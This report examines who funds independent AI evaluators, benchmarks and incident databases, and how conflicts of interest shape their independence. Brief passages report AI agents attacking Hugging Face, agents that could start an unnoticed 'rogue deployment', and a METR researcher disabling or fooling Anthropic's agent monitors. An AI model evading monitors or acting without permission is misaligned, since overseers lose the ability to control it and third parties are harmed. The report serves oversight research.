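# Who pays for independent AI testing: evaluators, university labs, benchmarks and incident databases

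## What independent AI checkers are and how they arose

Independent AI checkers are organisations that examine AI systems without building them. Some test a model before its public release. Others compare many models on the same set of questions, or record the harm AI does once people rely on it. The companies that build and release the models, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers also test their own models, and know far more about them than an outsider can. But the public has reason to doubt their results, because a developer that finds a serious fault may have to delay a product it wants to sell.

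*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and mentions internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow a test or approve a model early. Outside testers are also useful to honest developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives three reasons to use them: to confirm a company's own results, to add a second method, and to supply expertise the company lacks.

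### Four kinds of checker

Testing groups, which include nonprofits and businesses, closely examine individual models and sometimes whole companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Its early work measured what agents could do, from making small code edits to conducting AI research without human help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would notice.

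University labs do similar work as research. The best-known example is Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which runs many models through the same broad set of tests and publishes the results side by side.

Benchmark bodies maintain shared tests for a whole industry. One is MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. Some of its members make the products that its tests measure.

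Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI systems, but don't test the systems themselves. The AI Incident Database is run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. The database's *About* page gives as examples an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that leads police to arrest an innocent person. Its founders modeled the database on public accident records in transport, which help engineers avoid repeating accidents.

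The field is small, and the same people work in several parts of it. Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database and is its executive director. He also leads a group at MLCommons and co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### The basic terms

"Evaluation" is the broadest term. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) define it as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. People often use the word for different purposes. A regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a business may only want to know whether it can take over an office task. Burden and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying its risks.

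A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model is tested under the same conditions, so a difference in scores should come from the models. A leaderboard turns these scores, or users' votes, into a public ranking. Because the tasks are fixed, questions that have been made public can leak into the data developers use to train their next model, and a high score then proves very little. Some operators therefore keep some questions secret, as a holdout set.

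One way to test an AI system for danger is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. They look for its worst response, whereas a benchmark usually reports an average.

An audit is broader than a test of one model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses something, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit in their sense does both. It assesses a company's practices as well as its models against stated standards, with access to information that the company does not publish. METR (2026), for example, judged a company's reasoning when it reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automated research and development.

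How much an audit proves depends on how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they can catch glaring gaps but not deliberate concealment. At the second, they work for months and draw mainly on evidence they gather themselves. The top level, which the paper called infeasible as of January 2026, would let auditors rule out even well-organised deception. The definitions are useful even though several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that would carry out such audits, and so have a stake in the demand for audits.

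A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer writes it, including the parts that describe outsiders' findings.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm, though each database defines the term differently. An incident report is one account of such an event, usually a news article, and a single incident may have dozens of reports.

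### Where each checker enters a release

The developer's own staff usually test a model first, during and after training. Outside testing groups come next, if the developer lets them. METR, for example, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Government institutes also test some models at this stage, and Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

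For most readers, the system card released with a model is the only account of what the outside testers did. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that system cards often left out how outsiders had tested a model, and sometimes did not name the testers.

University labs and benchmark bodies can start once the model is on sale, since they need no more access than any customer has. Incident databases get involved last, and only if something goes wrong and somebody reports it. Audits of the company follow a separate schedule. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers of its models.

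Most public checking happens after a model is released, too late for a bad result to keep it off the market, though the result can still embarrass the developer.

### What "independent" means

A third-party evaluator is any organisation that tests an AI system and is neither the system's developer nor its customer. This definition includes competing developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have assessed the safety of each other's systems.

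Testing by the developer is the least independent arrangement, and using a separate internal audit team makes it only slightly more independent. Some companies call such teams independent because they are separate from the people who make the product, but Brundage and colleagues do not accept the label. Testing by someone the developer hires is more independent. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Evaluators that take no money from the developer are the most independent. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models.

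Independence depends on ownership as well as funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is hard to apply because many of the people with the right expertise own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from direct holdings and ask everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A developer could also own its evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, and it is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

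METR can refuse OpenAI's money, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to examine an unreleased OpenAI model. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users, and the few with more depended on the developers' goodwill.

The last part is control over publication. Even an evaluator with its own money and full access may have signed a contract that lets the developer remove passages from the report. These terms vary. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, lets OpenAI ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not for a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable.

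An organisation can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Accenture has so many other clients that it may depend on Anthropic less than a small nonprofit depends on continued access. The AI Incident Database can collect and publish reports without any developer's permission, but it contains only what journalists and other contributors have already found.

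### How the field developed

The first independent checks on AI were shared tests, known as benchmarks. Burden and colleagues trace benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, under which research groups worked on the same problem and compared results. Important later benchmarks include ImageNet (2009), for recognising images, and MMLU (2021), a large set of multiple-choice questions for language models. Researchers built these tests to compare systems and track progress, and mostly did not use them to judge whether a system was safe to release.

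The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, focused on what happened after AI systems were released. According to its list of contributors, staff of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society, did significant early work on it.

Specialised testing groups followed as language models grew more capable. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to METR's list of updates, the plan to separate dates from September 2023 and the new name from 4 December 2023.

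Governments entered the field at almost the same time. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests AI systems for misuse in areas such as biology and hacking, for effects on people and society, and for autonomous behavior. A year later, such institutes formed an international network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, according to NAAIMES (2026). The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its work as the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

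Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this was too late, since a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Events in 2026 supported that view, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final model could have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

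The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic promised such access in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon did the same. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun to admit a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much narrower than Altman's promise.

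### What any source of money has to provide

When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it conceded that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Donations, contracts, government grants and university budgets all pay for some of the work.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level costs $1 million or more, though they call the uncertainty very high. Continuous audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

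Developers update their systems often, so a careful test may describe a model that nobody uses any more, and a database that stops adding incidents soon loses much of its value. Testing and incident databases therefore need money every year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for this, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

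One safeguard against payers influencing results is to ensure that the fee does not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable report. Donors can also influence what gets tested, even without changing any results. A foundation that worries most about humans losing control of AI will probably pay for tests of that risk, while a tool that screens job applicants unfairly may never be tested.

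## Why builders earn more money and credit than checkers

A company that builds an AI model can cut off anyone who doesn't pay for it, but a tester who publishes a result can't stop businesses, regulators and rival testers from reading it for free. One reader's use of the result also doesn't leave less for others. Economists call something with these two features a public good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to benchmarks. The organisation that writes a hard test pays for the experts, for checking the answers and for finding out whether questions have leaked, while much of the benefit goes to researchers, regulators and companies that never shared the cost.

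### A worked example

Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs $1 million, roughly the starting price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a second-level audit. Fifty companies plan to build the model into their products, and knowing its faults in advance would save each of them $100,000, or $5 million in total. But no company will buy the test alone, because it would spend $1 million to save $100,000.

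If all fifty companies split the bill, each pays $20,000 and ends up $80,000 better off. But a company does better still if the others pay and it reads the published result for free. Suppose thirty companies form a group and pay about $33,000 each. If one leaves, the remaining 29 each pay about $1,000 more, still come out well ahead, and will probably carry on. The company that left keeps its $33,000 and gets the result anyway. Every member has the same incentive to leave, and if enough of them do, the group falls below the ten members it needs to break even and nobody runs the test.

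Now suppose a developer spends the same $1 million on software that is also worth $100,000 to each of the fifty companies. The developer can charge each company $60,000, refuse access to any that won't pay, and collect $3 million, even though the software is no more useful than the test.

A tester could also sell its report under a confidentiality agreement, so that only paying customers see it. That might cover the tester's costs, but regulators, journalists and the people the model affects would never see the findings. Or one large customer, such as a bank with $2 million at stake, might pay for the whole test. The bank would have little reason to publish the results, since its competitors would benefit too. Private demand for testing can therefore be strong while published tests lack funding.

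Esposito and Zhang express the shortfall in a small model. Let B be a benchmark's validity, meaning how well its scores track what AI systems can really do, and let V(B) be the value of that validity to everyone. I is the amount invested in the benchmark, and C(I) is the cost of that investment. Society does best by investing until

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

the point at which the next step of investment brings in exactly what it costs. A private producer collects only a fraction of the value, α, which lies between 0 and 1. It stops earlier, where

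α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

If a tester can collect a tenth of the value it creates, it stops spending when one more dollar would still bring the public ten dollars' worth of benefit. This shortfall follows directly from the assumption that α, the share of the value a tester collects, is less than 1. The model therefore explains why a shortfall would arise, but it can't be used to estimate the size. That would require measuring what valid tests are worth to society, and Esposito and Zhang concede that their own data don't settle this.

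The cost also recurs, because the producer must keep buying harder questions as models improve, and fewer people can write them. In their model, a question's power to tell two AI systems apart is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models already know the question. φ is highest when θ equals c. A question doesn't help rank the leading models if they all get it right, if they all get it wrong, or if it has leaked completely.

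A benchmark can become outdated within a year. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI scored 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the nonprofit Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Models age quickly too, but a developer can use income from the current model to fund the next one, while a group that gives its test away has to find another grant.

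### Who pays for bad news

A good score helps a developer sell its model, so developers have a reason to pay for tests they expect to pass. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents an evaluation of AI for mental health, notes that evaluations can attract publicity and funding, especially if they are released with a new model. The timing can be innocent, for example when the old tests are too easy for the model or don't cover something it can now do. But a developer can also publish a test on which its own new model scores highest, probably because the developer used that test while training the model.

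Bad scores are harder to sell than good ones. The developer loses sales, and companies that have already built the model into their products may have to replace it and explain why to their customers. Companies still deciding whether to buy the model would like to know about a bad score, but, as in the worked example, each hopes that another will pay for the test. Competitors have a reason to pay because they benefit from a rival's failure, but their funding would give readers a fair reason to doubt the result.

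Esposito and Zhang extend their model to firms that try to influence a benchmark's design. A firm gains when the benchmark gives more weight to questions its own models answer well, and this influence becomes more valuable as more depends on the score. The firm can get the same effect as tampering with the scoring by influencing which skills the test covers or when the organisers drop a question. Esposito and Zhang expect the market to supply too few independent tests and too many flattering ones. Their model establishes the incentive, but not how many firms act on it.

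A faulty system often harms people who are not its customers. Suppose the model in the example screens patients for a disease, and an undetected fault would cost patients $20 million in missed treatment. That loss doesn't raise the amount a hospital will pay for a test unless the hospital expects lawsuits, fines or damage to its reputation.

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with people who build AI for fields such as health and farming. One, a healthcare specialist in West Africa, said that if a model wrongly clears someone of eye disease, that person will go blind. Yet clients often wanted impressive performance without much thought for quality or safety, and some builders tuned their models to look good in demonstrations. Some faults took two or three years to appear, long after the client had made its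 decision, and by then patients or farmers were living with the consequences.

### Revenue and budgets

By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published in Epoch AI's newsletter in late August, put the total at $105 billion, with a reported $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI. These figures scale recent revenue up to a full year. The combined annualised figure had been about $30 billion at the start of 2026, so by late August the two companies had not yet taken in $100 billion over any twelve months.

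Evaluators' budgets are thousands of times smaller. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, or $15 million in all. At a rate of $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic take in that much in under an hour and a half. The $15 million is what METR said it could put to good use, which may differ from what it received. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in an online directory of nonprofits, gives a rougher figure for actual spending, an operating budget of about $8.2 million reported in 2025.

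Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after one of $8.5 million in April 2025. A grant of that size may have to last several years, so it would be wrong to compare all of it with one year of a developer's revenue. A pledge of $30 million over three years, for instance, is $10 million a year. Unlike a pledge, which ends on a known date, revenue also continues for as long as customers keep buying.

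Revenue is not all spare cash, either, because developers spend enormous sums on computing and pay for a good deal of testing themselves. A fairer comparison would set evaluators' budgets against what developers spend on their own safety tests. Still, one-tenth of one percent of $100 billion is $100 million, which would pay for more than 160 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of assurance. The industry could easily afford far more outside testing than it gets, which suggests that the problem is who has a reason to pay.

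### Competition for staff

Evaluators spend most of their money on staff, and developers want to hire the same people. In a fundraising appeal that seems to date from 2025, METR said that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. Judging those arguments takes staff who could work for a developer. METR called hiring the main limit on its research and said that fundraising limited hiring to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". An organisation asking for donations has an interest in saying this, but the claim is modest and the salaries METR offers support it.

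METR advertises a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and potentially much more for exceptional candidates. Its advertisement for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers $328,000 to $579,000. Few charities pay this much. The $5 million that METR wanted for one line of work would cover about 14 researchers at $350,000 each, before any spending on taxes, offices or computers.

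Even at these salaries, METR can't offer shares, because it is a nonprofit. A developer can pay its staff partly in equity, which may multiply in value if the company keeps growing. The combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Independence rules can add to the cost of leaving a developer for an evaluator. Under Anthropic's no-equity rule for evaluators, someone who leaves the company to check it may have to sell their shares as well as give up future ones.

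Out of the same concern for independence, METR now says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In its earlier appeal, it was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current policy excludes some of the people who understand its work best and have grown rich from the AI boom.

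People don't choose jobs on pay alone. In late 2025, METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham, who had most recently worked at OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that recruitment went well from March to June, with hires including researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. It attributes this to strong interest from candidates and generous donors. Some capable people evidently want to do this work, and more money lets METR hire more of them.

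Benchmark makers face a similar problem when they recruit experts to write questions. Esposito and Zhang analyse data from micro1, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals for AI training and evaluation. These professionals earned on average 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more when they worked on the hardest tasks. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. Since developers hire the same kinds of people to produce training data, a nonprofit that needs a specialist for a hard question may have to outbid them. The figures describe one platform, and micro1 stands to gain if clients believe that experts are scarce.

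### When checking does pay

Some checkers do attract money. Investors have backed Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. Accenture has its contract with Anthropic, and Goodfire could reportedly have sold itself to OpenAI for billions.

These cases show that some people do pay for evaluation. Esposito and Zhang open their paper with a list of technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, who have said that reliability or evaluation now holds back the use of AI. A company in that position has good reason to pay for testing, but it buys the testing for itself and can decide who sees the results. Goodfire's price is also weak evidence about testing in particular, because its research could help a developer build better models.

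The public-good argument applies to work that everyone can use. A commercial evaluator may publish some of its findings, and a nonprofit may do some paid work. The argument depends on how much of the published work would still be done if customers were the only source of income, and in the worked example none of it would be.

### Academic credit

University researchers work partly for reputation, which they build through papers, citations and appointments. The best-known evidence that AI research rewards building over the work that supports it is a study by Sambasivan and colleagues at Google. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people who applied AI in areas where mistakes can hurt someone, such as cancer detection, road safety and lending. Twenty-three were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States, and 14 were in East and West Africa. Most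 worked for startups or large companies, and only nine worked in universities. The interviews, about 75 minutes each, covered how people collected data, what went wrong later and what their employers rewarded.

The study's main finding was that 92 percent of those interviewed had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for a chain of failures caused by an earlier problem with data. Nearly half (45.3 percent) had experienced two or more in a single project. For example, systems trained on clean images failed when there was dust or rain, or when the camera had moved slightly. One team's model for predicting where poachers would strike predicted the wrong places because most of the past attacks were missing from its data.

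Sambasivan and colleagues traced many of these failures to incentives. Their interviewees said that working on models led to prestige and promotion. Papers about models brought citations, which helped people get jobs and research placements. Careful work on data was slow and hard for others to see. The paper's title quotes a healthcare practitioner in India.

The 92 percent figure often appears beside that sentence, but it is the share of interviewees who had experienced a data cascade, not the share who thought data work went unrewarded. The researchers found their interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, so the sample can't represent the whole field. The study is also about preparing data rather than testing models, though the two jobs overlap because whoever makes a benchmark has to collect examples, settle the right answers and document them. But a benchmark has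 an advantage over a cleaned-up dataset because other researchers may need to report their scores on it.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026), based on interviews with computer scientists about leaderboards, reports that all three of its participants in language processing faced reviewers who expected a comparison with the best existing models. One called it "a tradition". Researchers who study how people use computers felt no such pressure, nor did those in systems and privacy, where reviewers look for theoretical guarantees. Three people is a very small sample, but their account fits the success of the best-known benchmarks. When reviewers expect a score on a particular test, every new method brings the test's creators another citation. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet has tens of thousands of citations.

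Researchers can also publish such work at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. A peer-reviewed paper there counts when they apply for jobs, although the separate track could suggest to some hiring committees that the work is of a different rank from the main programme. Academia does give credit for tests, and a researcher whose benchmark catches on can do better than most people who build models.

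But that credit is uncertain, and money still affects who can earn it. One participant in *The Trust Paradox* complained that reviewers asked why the team hadn't used larger models, which an academic budget could not cover. The participant thought it unfair to compete with researchers at Google. Another looked for topics that existing leaderboards had missed, because there was little left to discover on the crowded ones. Seeking credit can improve testing in this way, by leading researchers to areas that nobody has measured.

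### Starting a test and keeping it going

The person who introduces a benchmark gets the citations. Someone who spends the next three years correcting its answers, replacing leaked questions and running new models through it may produce nothing that counts as a new paper. The same is true of a researcher who repeats another group's test and gets the same result.

The evidence that builders earn more money and credit than checkers is mostly indirect. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) draws on interviews with people who apply AI to social problems and who, like checkers, do a lot of work that academic measures don't count. One participant described PhD students who could spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while their peers published about three a year. Another presented fieldwork as an "applications" section to improve a paper's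 chances, and a third added trivial theorems to satisfy traditional reviewers. Maintaining a benchmark also takes months and produces little that reviewers would call new.

Older theory supports this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a study of incentives in peer review, draws on the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who explained in 1991 why rewarding people for easily measured work diverts their effort from other work. It also cites a 2016 model by Smaldino and McElreath, in which choosing scientists by their publications spreads weaker methods even though nobody cheats. Applied to AI testing, these ideas predict many new benchmarks and few people maintaining the old ones. If so, the number of published benchmarks would be a poor measure of how well researchers have checked today's models.

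Evaluators do repeat studies and maintain tests when someone pays for that work directly. METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affect software developers' speed, with 16 developers and 246 tasks. By November 2025 it was repeating and extending the trial with around 40 developers, who had already completed about 300 tasks. It was also repairing some of the tasks it uses to measure AI agents and writing longer ones, because the leading models could now finish many of the originals. Donors pay for this work, so it can go ahead whether or not a journal would publish a second study of the same question.

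## Testing groups funded by donations

Donations fund most of the work at several of the best-known testing groups. These groups have no clients to please and can choose their own questions. But they often depend on a small number of donors, some of whom have invested in the companies being tested.

### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a paper from ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, is the widest survey of this money. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 system cards and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers themselves ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card, and the same outside groups appear across developers. In some cases, a developer had funded a group that helped to evaluate its models.

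The researchers also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies much of the funding. A shared funder proves little by itself, because some overlap would happen by chance. If ten evaluators each picked one funder at random from a list of ten, the probability that all ten picked different funders would be less than 1 in 2,700. But the researchers found significantly more concentration than random allocation would produce, so chance can't be the whole explanation. That doesn't show that funders influence results, because a foundation that worries about one risk will naturally support several groups that study it.

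The map also includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes don't name the outside testers. A donor who gives through a pooled fund may not appear in any public record, so the true concentration could be higher or lower than the map shows. A count of evaluations also gives a short test the same weight as one that took months, and it may leave out METR's long reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which METR publishes on its own site.

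### METR

METR's first large grant came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the nonprofit known for its talks. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) puts total funding for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, at about $38 million. About $17 million of this was for METR to test how well AI systems can act on their own. RAND's part of the project was mainly about deliberate misuse. The initiative's members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and its other grantees that year included the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. METR did not say which members paid for Canary, but few of them are known mainly for funding work on AI.

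In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, nearly five times the $15 million it had sought for its 2026 work. The money may have to last several years, but the total shows that a well-known evaluator can now raise large sums without selling anything to a developer. METR plans to spend the money on measuring what AI agents can do on their own, testing the systems that monitor them and investigating incidents, among other work.

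METR names many of its donors but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether its largest donor provides a tenth of its money or more than half. Some donors are large foundations with broad interests, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Others specialise more in AI or in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long worried about dangerous AI. These include the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The list also includes the British government's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of METR's income.

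AI developers give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they charge customers for using their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for formal evaluations. A developer could withdraw this in-kind support, but donors could replace at least some of it. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for its computing budget.

METR moved in stages from accepting some gifts from developers' staff to refusing them all. In March 2026, it told the news site Transformer that it refused gifts from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR had already turned down some donations to protect its impartiality. By December, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out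 all donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. "At the direction of" covers gifts made through charitable funds, which wealthy people often use and which send money on the donor's instructions. The wording doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares.

### AVERI, Transluce and Epoch AI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) made a different choice about gifts from staff. AVERI is a think tank that wants outside audits to become normal practice, and it plans to run only a few pilot audits. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI for seven years. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target when it launched in January 2026. The full $13 million would pay for 14 staff for two years,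 or about $464,000 per person per year including all other costs.

AVERI accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, since a worried employee has few other ways to pay for outside scrutiny. But many of them own shares that could fall in value after a bad audit. As another safeguard, no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. The risk is also smaller for a think tank than for a group that judges particular models.

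Other AVERI donors have interests of their own. The AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems, could gain business if audits become common. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for examining other AI systems, set a target of $11 million for the year in an appeal on the funding site Manifund, apparently from around the end of 2025. About 20 percent of its funding at the time came from customers, and it hoped to turn that income into a sustainable business. It said donations would give it time to do so and let it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge".

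Only a small part of a testing group's budget may go to tests. In the appeal, Transluce planned to spend 60 percent of the money on expanding its research, including more staff and computing power, and 15 percent on evaluating new models and risks of urgent public concern. That 15 percent would be $1.65 million if it raised the full $11 million. The research can also help other testers. More than 25 organisations, including METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing records of what AI agents have done. If Transluce earns more from such tools, some of its customers may be companies whose models it also tests.

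Of the four groups, Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and studies trends in AI, publishes the most detailed accounts. The donations it lists with amounts, going back to June 2022, total about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million (about 96 percent). The total excludes most gifts under $70,000, a grant from Schmidt Sciences with no stated amount, and income from contracts.

Epoch AI's contracts include work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. One of these projects, the FrontierMath benchmark made with OpenAI, led to a dispute. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies. It argues that these shares would rise when AI is advancing fast, which is when its work matters most. This is a sensible way to manage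 the risk, but it gives an organisation that measures the AI industry a stake in the industry's success.

### What donors make possible

METR's randomised trial found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have had little reason to pay for or publish that finding, while a donor could fund the study without preferring a particular result.

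Donations also let a group compare competitors. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR still needed all four companies to agree to give it access, but if one of them had commissioned the study, its rivals would have been less likely to share secrets with the evaluator.

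As part of that work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. In the published result, METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, so it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

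Relying on donations can also influence an evaluator's results. METR publishes a progress report showing supporters what their money has made possible, and it needs some of them to give again. Many donors give because they fear a catastrophe, so a group that kept finding nothing to worry about might struggle to raise money. Worried donors may therefore push an evaluator towards alarming results, just as a developer's contract pushes it towards reassuring ones. Neither pressure has to be deliberate, and an evaluator can resist both by publishing its methods and data.

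The tests donors pay for also reflect their priorities. The Audacious grant covered autonomous agents and deliberate misuse, but not everyday harms such as bias. Transluce's plans include mental health and child safety, but it intended to spend only 15 percent of its budget on all testing of new models and urgent risks.

### Few donors and uneven income

Epoch AI shows how lopsided the relationship between donor and evaluator can be. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as the grantmaking partner of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple gave away more than $600 million in 2025, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Coefficient's October 2026 grant of $22.7 million to Epoch AI equals less than 4 percent of that sum but nearly half the total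 of the donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts. If the two disagreed, Coefficient could easily fund other groups, while Epoch AI would have to replace almost all of its donations.

In an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to help correct its blind spots. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so some of the journalism about this concentration depends on Coefficient's money.

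A large donor can also stop funding a group for reasons unrelated to the group's work. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of causes that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the surprise. A cut that is minor for a foundation of that size may remove most of a small charity's income.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests safety methods for AI companies, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop probably makes Redwood's finances look worse than they are, because American nonprofits often record a grant for several years as income in the year they receive the promise. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, so $10 million would have lasted it more than three years at that rate. But its assets also shrank from $12 million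 to $6.5 million in two years, and a group that is drawing down its reserves can't safely promise new researchers long-term jobs.

METR seems less vulnerable to losing a donor than Epoch AI or Redwood because it has many donors of different kinds. It is also the best-known AI evaluator. A new group without that reputation may have to start with one or two specialist funders, and foundations with broader interests may not notice it until much later.

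### Donors with shares in AI companies

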